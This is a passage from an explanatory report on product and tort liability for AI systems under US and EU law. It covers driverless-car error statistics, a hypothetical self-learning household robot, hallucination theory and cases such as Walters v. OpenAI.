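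Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 bars claims that target a platform's ranking. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a dangerous challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, because it regarded the recommendations as TikTok's own expression. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise a murderer. A claim about the engagement objective could therefore fail in one state and go to trial in another. Chatbot makers have a weaker case under Section 230, because their models, rather than other users, write the answers.

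Defendants also cite the user's conduct. In Raine, OpenAI has cited misuse and limits on liability, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer answered that OpenAI had twice changed its specification to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If that is right, the misuse defence is much weaker, because a company can hardly call a conversation misuse when it told the model to have it. Courts can also account for the user's conduct by dividing the damages, as in Benavides.

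Causation may be the hardest issue in the chatbot cases. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's motion to dismiss her claim, which argues that the company could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. People who confide in a chatbot before a suicide or a crime are often in serious trouble already, so plaintiffs need more than an appalling transcript to show that the model made a difference. Useful evidence would include how the person behaved before and after using the chatbot, and how often a safer version would have directed similar users to help.

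On the issue of warnings, the defendants in Garcia argued that the mother had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or usually read warnings. Judge Conway found it enough that the mother said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers.

### Proposals for reform

The American Law Institute began a project in 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI, with Geistfeld as its lead author. Such principles are advice to judges and legislators and bind nobody until a court or legislature adopts them. They could still be influential, as the Restatement has been, particularly on questions that few courts have addressed, such as whether a model's design is its training recipe or its weights.

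Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises. Companies that deploy a system could be liable if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it. The bill would settle the dispute over whether an app like Character.AI is a product, but an injured person would still have to prove what was wrong with the model's design. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

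## The EU Product Liability Directive and products that keep learning

If the moose car crashed in Sweden instead of Maine, the injured passenger would not have to choose between alleging a manufacturing defect and a design defect, because EU law has one test for both. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, regardless of how careful the manufacturers were. The Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither law until a correction in May 2026.

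### Software as a product

Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now includes software in its definition of a product. To explain why, the legislators note in the recitals, which help courts interpret the articles, that software can cause damage when it runs, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Under the directive, a company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer.

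Information, however, is not a product, so nobody can use the Directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. This raises the same difficulty for chatbots as Judge Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas expressed in it. An e-book that recommends a fatal dose of a drug falls outside the Directive, but a chatbot that recommends the same dose is a program that composed its answer by running. There is a good argument that the Directive therefore covers the chatbot, but no court has decided. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* discusses whether the rules extend to chatbots and social media.

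The Directive also allows claims only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or lost money alone is not enough. An applicant whom Amsterdam's welfare score wrongly flagged would therefore have no claim under the Directive, while a patient who became seriously ill because a care-management score ranked her too low might have one.

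### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular buyer expected or the maker planned. *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, a 2022 study of the burden of proof, described a defective product as one that departs from its producer's specifications or from general safety requirements. Article 7 does not define defects by the producer's specifications, so proof that a car worked exactly as its engineers trained it would not defeat a claim that it was defective.

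Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine that Article 7 lists. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the recitals includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. This would probably cover a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers well. Courts also consider instructions and labels, but a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect. A recall is relevant evidence but does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

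When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts also consider any failure to prevent it. Emergency braking and sepsis alarms seem to belong in this group. But all such systems miss some cases, and Article 7 sets no acceptable miss rate.

In deciding whether a product is defective, a court also considers timing, normally the moment when the product reached the market. If the maker keeps control after that, the relevant moment is when its control ends, and a maker has control for as long as it can supply software updates. Suppose a car sold in 2027 still receives updates in 2031, by which time the public can reasonably expect cars to brake for moose. Its maker cannot rely only on what people expected in 2027. However, a car is not defective merely because a better one has come out.

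Article 7 also lists the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to recital 32, people may expect makers to design software that prevents hazardous behaviour. A maker whose product has the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

The recital can be read narrowly, to mean that a maker cannot excuse dangerous behaviour by saying that the product taught itself. Read alone, it could make the maker liable for every unexpected harm, but recitals cannot override the articles, and Article 7 treats learning as only one circumstance among several. For example, a robot that learns to hum and startles someone into dropping a cup has caused unexpected harm, but the public is hardly entitled to expect a robot that never startles anyone.

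It is less clear whether recital 32 covers a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after sale. Such a model can also surprise its engineers, as the sticker rule did, but it does not develop anything new in use. The passage follows a sentence about learning after sale, so it probably applies only to products that keep learning. This makes little difference to the moose car, because the expectation that makers will prevent hazardous behaviour also applies to frozen models.

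### What the injured person has to prove

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 lets courts presume some of this, and the maker may then try to rebut the presumption.

A court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The Directive does not define malfunction, but the legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. An injured customer need not find out whether her bottle had a crack or the whole series had a bad design. On this view, the event itself makes the malfunction obvious, so a car can malfunction even if its weights match the maker's master copy. A car that drives into a parked fire engine in daylight would probably qualify, whatever its training data contained. One missed blood clot would not, because even a good scan reader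 misses some. A flattering answer from a chatbot would not either, because it can look like good service.

Article 10(4) offers a more promising route for most failures as trained. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold even after the maker has disclosed its evidence:

- the injured person faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity;
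- she shows that the point is likely.

The recitals name machine learning as a source of such complexity. They add that she need not explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make her case harder to prove. "Likely" is meant to be easier to show than the high degree of probability that national courts often require. Suppose her expert runs the same retraining experiment as in the American case, and six of the ten detectors trained with pictures of moose brake in time, while none of the ten trained without them does. A court that requires a high degree of probability might find six out of ten too few to prove that the missing pictures caused the crash, but the result makes it likely that they did.

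This route helps less with proving the defect itself. The passenger still has to show that the car was probably less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and complexity is only part of that difficulty. Even if she knew every weight in the network, the court would still have to decide how often a detector may miss a moose, because it can presume facts about the detector but not the standard the detector must meet.

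Two other presumptions depend on the maker's conduct. If the passenger's claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court can presume a defect. The order can require the maker to compile its test results on large animals into a new document. It probably cannot require new training runs, because Article 9 covers only evidence already at the maker's disposal.

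A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The law firm Freshfields expects courts to consider breaches of the AI Act directly when deciding whether a product is defective. For now the Act is of little help to injured people, who will have to rely on other safety law because most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet.

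### Defects that arise later, and defects nobody could find

Article 11 exempts a maker from liability if it proves the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The maker of a wheel might show that years of potholes caused a crack. But the maker cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

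That last exception could matter a great deal for distribution shift. The maker of the scan reader that missed more blood clots after a hospital bought new scanners could argue that the product was sound when it shipped and that the hospital changed the conditions. But a court might attribute the defect to a missing update if the maker could have sent one that restored the old detection rate. The maker's best reply is that the legislators discuss missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem and state that the Directive creates no duty to provide any. Yet Article 11 refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which covers more than security patches.

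Another defence applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The maker's own knowledge does not set the standard. Few failures as trained would qualify. Engineers may not have known that their detector missed moose, but anyone with a few hundred photographs could have found out. The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on how expensive it would have been to look for it, so a maker could not rely on the fact that nobody can test every animal in every light.

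Control after sale also matters for the Article 11 defence that a defect could not have been discovered with the knowledge available. The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while the maker controlled it, which a maker could read as a choice between two dates. The recital on this defence mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a maker that sold a product in 2027 and learns of a weakness in 2029, while it can still send updates, cannot rely on the weakness having been unknown in 2027. Member states may also exclude the defence for particular kinds of product.

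### The pacemaker ruling

In 2005 a pacemaker manufacturer wrote to doctors that a sealing component in one of its lines might slowly degrade, which could drain the battery and stop the device without warning. It recommended that they consider replacing the pacemakers. It also warned that a magnetic switch in some implanted defibrillators could stick and prevent a life-saving shock. German health insurers sued Boston Scientific, which by then owned the manufacturer, for the cost of the replacement operations, although nobody had shown that the particular devices removed were faulty.

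Hunton & Williams' *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015) reports the EU Court of Justice's ruling that if products in the same group or production series have a "potential defect", a court may treat any one of them as defective without finding the defect in that unit. According to Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015), the pacemakers in the case had a risk of failure 17 to 20 times the normal level. The defibrillators had four recorded failures among 46,000 devices, or about 0.009%. The Court accepted such small numbers because of the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

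The seals would fail in some of the pacemakers in the series but not in most, and a surgeon could not tell which without operating. Copies of a frozen model have the same weights, so showing that one copy misses moose is direct evidence about all of them, and the passenger hardly needs the ruling to establish that. She would still have to show that the defect caused her injury, as the law firm Michelmores points out. If fog had hidden the moose from any detector, the gap in the training data would not have caused the crash.

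The ruling would be dangerous for makers if "potential defect" meant any chance of an error, since every learned model has one. Hunton & Williams raise this objection using the example of a line of thermostats that each have a 1% chance of measuring inaccurately, and doubt that a court should call them all defective. Lucas Bergkamp, a lawyer at the firm, concludes in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (2015) that the Court's test "may itself be defective". Legislators have since written a narrower version of the test into recital 30, which refers to a series in which one product has already been proved defective and mentions products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Noerr had earlier noted that the German court's follow-up judgments left it unclear how far the ruling applied beyond implants.

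English judges have disagreed about how to decide what people are entitled to expect from a product. In 2001 one judge applied the 1985 Product Liability Directive to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. He held the infected blood defective even though no test could identify it at the time, because the public expected clean blood and it was irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the infection. In 2016 another judge, in a case about a broken artificial hip, thought that a court could weigh a product's benefits against its risks and consider whether a safer design was possible.

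For a trained model, the first approach treats an unavoidable error much like an infected bag of blood. The second revives much of the American debate about alternative designs. Supporters of the first can argue that strict liability works like insurance, since the maker compensates the injured person and spreads the cost over all its customers. Opponents can answer that if every unavoidable error counts, the word "defective" no longer limits liability. The new Directive leaves this open, because it requires courts to consider all the circumstances and its list of them neither includes nor excludes the cost of a safer design.

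### A robot that learned from one household

A hypothetical household robot, sold in Austria in January 2027, carries laundry and dishes. At first it moves at half a metre per second and stays a metre away from people. It keeps learning after the sale, and its training objective rewards fast, uninterrupted errands. The couple who own it step aside whenever they hear it coming. By April it moves at 1.2 metres per second and passes within 20 centimetres of them, because it has learned that people get out of the way. Then an 80-year-old visitor stands still in the corridor, and the robot knocks her down and breaks her hip.

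An object moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the robot can slow by one metre per second each second, it needed about 13 centimetres to stop in January and 72 in April. It had learned to leave a gap much shorter than its stopping distance.

The visitor can sue even though she did not buy the robot. Guests are foreseeable in a home, and the public can reasonably expect a household robot not to run them down. An instruction in the manual to keep visitors out of the corridor would not free the maker from liability. The visitor can argue that the collision was an obvious malfunction. If the maker replies that she stepped into the robot's path, she can request records of the robot's speed and distance and fall back on Article 10(4).

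The maker might blame the couple, who in effect trained the robot. Under Article 13, the acts of third parties do not reduce what the maker owes the visitor, though it might recover some of that money from the couple under national law. In the Benavides case, by contrast, the driver's share of the blame reduced the compensatory damages that Tesla owed.

Although the habit appeared after the sale, the maker could not use the defence for later defects, because it supplied the learning software and can still update it. Its engineers could also have discovered the problem by having people step aside for three months and then standing a dummy in the corridor.

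Suppose instead that the maker had trained the robot in test homes where its staff stepped aside, and had frozen the weights before sale. The visitor would probably win in either case, but she would have to prove different things in each.

| | Frozen robot | Robot that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the habit exists | In every copy from the day of sale | In this home, and perhaps some others |
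| What a test of another copy shows | How this robot would have behaved | At most, what the learning procedure can produce |
| "The defect arose later" | Wrong on the facts | Unavailable while the maker controls the software |
| Evidence to secure | The software version | The weights as they were on the day of the accident |

The last row could decide the case, because a robot that keeps learning may learn from the collision to slow down, and its dangerous behavior may be gone by the time an expert examines it. If the law required the robot to keep records and it kept none, the court would presume a defect. Without such a requirement, the maker may have no records to disclose.

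The pacemaker ruling may be more useful here than for the frozen robot. If 30 of 10,000 robots have learned to move too fast, nobody can tell from the outside which robot will be next, just as nobody could tell which pacemaker's seal would fail. The robots all share a learning procedure that doesn't limit speed. A court could treat that procedure as the defect, even in a robot that still moves slowly.

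The case becomes harder if the maker ends support in 2032 and the robot learns its habit in 2034, because the maker could then argue that the defect arose after it lost control of the robot. The visitor's best answer is that the robot already lacked a speed limit in 2027 and the habit only revealed this. Recital 32 supports her, since the maker chose to sell a robot that could change in this way.

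By then she would also have little time left to bring a claim, because claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market. If learning changes a product substantially, the legislators treat the result as a new product with a new ten-year period. But unless a more specific safety rule applies, a change counts as substantial only if the maker did not foresee it in the original risk assessment. And if a robot speeds up a little every week, there is no obvious date on which it became a new product.

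### National laws and the missing directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament. EU directives bind governments, so an injured person cannot enforce one directly against a company. If Austria had still not put the Directive into law when the robot went on sale, a court there would have to interpret the country's 1988 act as closely to the Directive as its wording allows.

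In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new Product Liability Directive. It would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove, including claims against companies that use AI systems made by someone else. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, criticised the two proposals together as a "half-hearted approach". The Commission formally withdrew the AI Liability Directive on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). The EU now has common liability rules only for AI products that injure consumers or other individuals (Rimkutė, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2025).

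Some members of the European Parliament want to bring AI liability rules back, but lawmakers are split (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Until they agree, the Amsterdam applicant would have to rely on national law or on the rules on discrimination and data protection. So would a small business that lost money because a model gave it bad advice, since the Directive compensates only individuals.

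## When an expected error counts as a defect

Neither the EU's Directive nor American product law states how many errors a learned system may make. The number cannot be zero, because AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that wider use will inevitably harm some people. A maker can answer many complaints by calling the error expected, meaning that the maker knew or could have predicted errors of that kind and frequency before release. That may be a good answer for one missed blood clot, but it is a poor one for a car that keeps driving past stopped school buses, the behaviour that led to Waymo's 2025 recall.

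### What a single error proves

Suppose a sound pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000, a bad one misses 10 in 1,000, and 1 detector in 100 is bad. If a detector misses somebody, the odds that it is bad rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. It is still most likely a sound detector making an expected error.

Some errors are much stronger evidence of a defect than others. Suppose one detector in 100 is defective, and that a defective detector misses a parked fire engine in daylight once in 1,000 times, while a working one does so once in ten million. After one such miss, the odds are 10,000 to 99 that the detector is defective, which makes it almost certain. This is why American juries may infer a defect from steering that locks, and why the EU presumes one after an "obvious malfunction". For an ordinary error, a court needs to know how often the product makes it, and where.

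### Ten failures in ten million miles

A fleet of driverless cars might have ten collisions in ten million miles, on many kinds of roads and for different reasons. Engineers can study each collision, but a change that would have prevented one may not prevent any of the others, and could cause new collisions elsewhere.

In another version, nine of the ten happen on single-lane bridges, where the cars fail to give way to oncoming traffic. These bridges make up 0.1% of the fleet's miles, which is 10,000 miles. The rate there is

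9 collisions / 10,000 miles = 900 per million miles

On all other roads the rate is about 0.1 per million. The fleet's average is still one per million, exactly as before.

The bridge collisions look much more like a defect. They seem to have a common cause, so one repair might prevent nine tenths of the fleet's collisions. Most of the danger also falls on the few people who live across such a bridge, who gain little from the cars' excellent record on other roads. Chance is an implausible explanation, because if collisions were equally likely on every mile, the probability of at least two of the ten falling on these bridges would be about 1 in 22,000.

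That last figure assumes that someone chose the bridges before looking at the collisions. If an analyst divides the roads into 1,000 categories of equal mileage and searches for any category with two of the ten collisions, she will find one by luck about 4% of the time. Nine of the ten in one category is far too many to explain this way. If she finds a small cluster by searching, she should check it on new miles or drive some test cars over the bridges.

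The scattered collisions may also be unacceptable, because errors are called scattered when nobody has yet found what they have in common. These collisions may all have happened at dusk, or in the week after the same software update.

### Five benchmarks for the same fleet

A rate of 900 collisions per million miles is alarming only when compared with a benchmark. Human drivers might collide just as often on single-lane bridges, in which case the problem would be the bridges, not the fleet. The table compares the fleet's rate with five possible benchmarks, using invented figures.

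| Benchmark | Overall | On the bridges | Result for the fleet (1 overall, 900 on the bridges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's specification | At most 2 | No separate limit | Passes |
| A careful human driver | 4 | 20 | Passes overall, fails on the bridges |
| A typical competing product | 3 | 850 | Passes overall, about the same on the bridges |
| The best available model | 0.8 | 30 | Fails narrowly overall, badly on the bridges |
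| What users expect | No figure | The car gives way | Fails on the bridges |

The specification is easy to apply, but the maker wrote it. A separate limit for each type of road would have exposed the problem only if someone had thought to include bridges.

A human benchmark for automated driving must specify which drivers it uses, because the average includes people driving drunk or asleep. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, according to Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues in *Public perceptions on safety automated vehicles*. The comparison must also use similar driving conditions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that in Pennsylvania the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor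 of about five.

Comparing a model with competing products can miss a gap they all share, as they did with crossing traffic in 2016. Comparing it with the best model avoids this problem but may make every other product on the market defective. That comparison is fairer when the better model was one of the maker's own. For example, a maker that trained ten candidates with equal test scores could have compared them further by driving a car with each one over a bridge.

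In *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles*, Carnat argues that a test based on users' expectations requires an unreasonable level of safety from self-driving cars. The test works better for the bridges, where an ordinary person expects the car only to do what every learner driver must do.

### Judging the fleet or judging the driver

Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, argued in 2019 that courts should test the system as a whole, because computers and people make different mistakes. A court would ask whether the fleet causes too many accidents, not whether a careful person would have avoided this particular one. A fleet that prevents a thousand ordinary collisions may cause a few that no person would have caused, and a court that looked only at those few could condemn a product that makes the roads much safer.

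Borghetti (2019), in *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?*, doubts that comparing outcomes can settle whether an AI system is defective. Comparing one accident with what a human would have done is open to Wagner's objection. If the court compares whole records instead, it must decide how much worse than its competitors a product may be, and the law of defects gives no figure for that. Borghetti therefore questions whether defect is a suitable basis for liability in such cases.

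Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, take nearly the opposite approach from Wagner's. They propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If the computer drives in a way that would be negligent if a person did it, the injured party could sue the manufacturer for negligence, and the manufacturer could still argue that the injured party was partly to blame. If a driverless car ran a red light and hit someone on a crossing, the victim would have to prove what the car did, as in any traffic case, but would not need an expert on neural networks. Ryan Abbott's proposal to compare computers with reasonable people is similar, but Widen and Koopman's is easier to apply because traffic law already sets out much of what a reasonable driver does.

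In a later article, Koopman and Widen argue that a good record should not excuse bad driving. A person who has driven perfectly for 40 years is still liable for running a red light while drunk, and someone who has saved a thousand lives may not kill one person with impunity. Their analogy is persuasive about compensation but weaker as a guide to whether the product should be on the road, since nobody has to decide whether to replace a good human driver with a worse one after a single crash.

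A human standard may also be too low. A car with radar can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road whom a careful driver would miss. If the software discards the radar signal and the car hits her, the car has driven no worse than a person would, even though better software would have saved her.

Wagner's test would probably clear the fleet in the bridge example, while Widen and Koopman's would make the manufacturer liable for each collision in which a careful driver would have given way. But their test would treat nine such collisions on bridges the same as nine scattered across the country, although only the bridge collisions suggest a single thing to repair. A court or regulator could deal with this by applying Wagner's test separately to each important driving situation. If the situations are divided too finely, though, even an excellent fleet will look terrible in one of them. The categories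 should be ones that engineers could have listed in advance, such as bridges, school buses and roadworks, and each should contain enough miles for a fair comparison.

### Waymo's average

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or 3.8 per million miles.

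An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, supports the general picture. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. If Waymo moved half its Phoenix cars to San Francisco, its average advantage would probably shrink even if the software stayed the same.

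Part of the advantage may also come from the vehicle. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that is safer than the average car only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking, even though the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a risk subsidy. There is no evidence that it explains Waymo's results, but a comparison with human drivers in equally modern cars would test this.

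Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. Koopman and Widen give a rate for the United States of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause fewer than four deaths in 271 million miles, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

Even so, 82% is not a bad result. Loupia also reports larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists, so Waymo does not seem to have made its passengers safer at the expense of people outside the car. Yet *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California called the same cars an "imminent hazard" when it barred them from freeways in November. The two judgements are compatible, because a count of injury crashes leaves out incidents in which nobody is hurt.

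A better average safety record than human drivers does not excuse a behaviour that Waymo can correct. If a software update keeps the cars out of closed lanes and changes nothing else, it removes one danger without reducing the fleet's advantage over human drivers. Koopman and Widen illustrate the point with an imaginary fleet that halves road deaths, but in which every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept the company leaving that problem alone because it had saved so many others.

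The average does matter when someone proposes to stop the service. On Waymo's figures, every million miles its passengers travelled with human drivers instead would add about three injury crashes. A long ban on all of Waymo's driving, imposed over a behaviour that had hurt nobody, could therefore do more harm than the behaviour. This is less certain for the Californian ban, which covers only freeways, because the figure of 3.8 is for the mix of roads Waymo's cars have driven on so far.

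Waymo could also argue that its engineers have limited time, and that a recall over a conspicuous but harmless mistake delays work on a less visible one that injures people. That is a reasonable argument about which repair to make first, but it does not show that the behaviour was acceptable.

### Why a language model's errors are predictable

Chatbots make expected errors too, and for some of them there is a theorem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, whose work on guessing and birthdays appeared earlier, compare writing with a simpler task. Take a collection in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting. It classes a statement as valid if the probability that it would write that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false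 statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and how often the model generates them.

There are two kinds of sorting error, and both lead to false statements. One is a false statement above the threshold, which the model will sometimes generate. The other is a true statement below the threshold, where it belongs to a large group of statements to which the model assigns low probability. A calibrated model generates statements from this group as often as they appear in the training text, and most of those it generates are false because the group contains far more false statements than true ones. The formula has a factor of 2 because each kind of error affects only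 half of the collection.

For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements about birthdays and δ is one percentage point, it will give a false answer at least 18% of the time.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains plenty, which should lead the model to make more errors. The proof also covers only models that have had no training beyond pre-training, and it is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small because pre-training uses the same penalty as the apple sorter, −ln p. If δ were large, the algorithm could lower that penalty by scaling the model's probabilities up or down.

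False answers are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know." Such a program would be a badly calibrated model of human writing, but chatbot users don't need that calibration. Developers can move a model toward this behavior in post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

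Their remedy is to state a confidence level t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right loses 8 points on average. Answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

*Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, notes that the earlier version has no notion of truth. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is correct. The 2025 theorem can define errors as actual falsehoods, which is closer to what a court would care about. Another weakness is that the account of post-training is only an argument about incentives, since Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their proposed scoring to see how many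 false answers it would prevent.

The theorem weakens the legal excuse that a developer could not have known, since the theorem predicts that false statements will occur and roughly where. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they often invent facts about people who appear only once in the training text. A chatbot's average accuracy can therefore hide a cluster of errors, much as the driverless fleet's average did, and those errors concern the people whose details are hardest for readers to check.

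### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real complaint in a lawsuit about firearms. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that ChatGPT failed several times and then invented a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

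The judge gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information", according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Second, according to the ABA Journal, she found neither negligence nor actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Third, Walters had no damages to recover. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that he had not shown that Riehl even believed the summary.

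The second reason matters most for expected errors. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, writes that the court refused to make a developer liable for every false statement merely because its model is known to produce some. That seems right for a claim based on fault, since otherwise no degree of care would be enough. Goldman is less happy that the court referred to industry standards, because disputes about what the industry is and what its standards are can make lawsuits expensive. Such standards also bring back the earlier problem with comparing developers to their peers, which is that all of them may be using tests that reward guessing.

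The ruling has limited reach because it comes from one trial court and concerns defamation, not whether ChatGPT was a defective product. The warning mattered because Riehl, the only reader, had seen it and doubted the summary. If he had believed the summary and published it, his readers would not have seen ChatGPT's warning, and Walters might have lost his job.

### What turns an expected error into a defect

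A warning helps most when it reaches someone who can act on it. A warning in a car's manual can reach the driver but not a pedestrian in the car's path. Walters never had a chance to heed the warning that protected OpenAI from his claim. The warning also has to be specific enough to use. If one answer in 50 is false and the chatbot's only warning is that it makes mistakes, a careful user has to check all 50. If it marks five answers as doubtful and the false one is usually among them, she can check those five. Disclosure can also count against a maker, because it proves the maker knew about the error and had time to look for a remedy.

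The cost of a remedy often decides whether an expected error counts as a defect. Suppose the driverless fleet grows to 500 million miles a year, of which 500,000 are on single-lane bridges. At 900 collisions per million miles, it will have 450 a year there, and at $20,000 each they will do $9 million of damage. A rule that makes the cars wait for oncoming traffic costs $2 million and causes 30 extra rear-end collisions elsewhere, which add $600,000. Leaving the cars as they are is therefore hard to defend. The scattered collisions would number about 50 a year and cost $1 million, but they have no common cause, so the maker might spend many times that without preventing most of them.

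Severity can matter more than frequency. Two chatbots each give a wrong drug dose in one answer out of 10,000. The first chatbot's wrong doses are usually off by about 5%. The second misplaces the decimal point, so its wrong doses are ten times too high or too low. Only the second is likely to kill somebody, and a simple check against the maximum safe dose would stop half of its errors. A court could reasonably find the second chatbot defective and the first one not. Under US vehicle law, too, very few failures are enough to establish a defect if the danger is great.

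Errors can amount to a defect without forming a cluster. The decimal-point errors, for example, may be spread evenly over every drug in the pharmacy. A cluster also doesn't always indicate a defect. If a sepsis alarm misses more cases among cancer patients but no available model does better, the cluster is a reason to warn doctors but not evidence of a bad design. It would be evidence of a bad design if a comparison showed that the maker could have avoided it.

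Whether an expected error counts as a defect can also change after the sale, even if the error rate does not. The maker of the driverless cars may have had no particular reason to test single-lane bridges before release. If its engineers review collisions by type of road, the second one on such a bridge should prompt a test, because two would be so unlikely by chance. The EU's trend reporting for medical devices, which looks for increases, would not necessarily catch this error, because its rate has been constant from the start. By the ninth collision the maker has had seven more warnings, and it can no longer say that it expected the error and reasonably accepted it unless it can explain why it did not make the cars wait.
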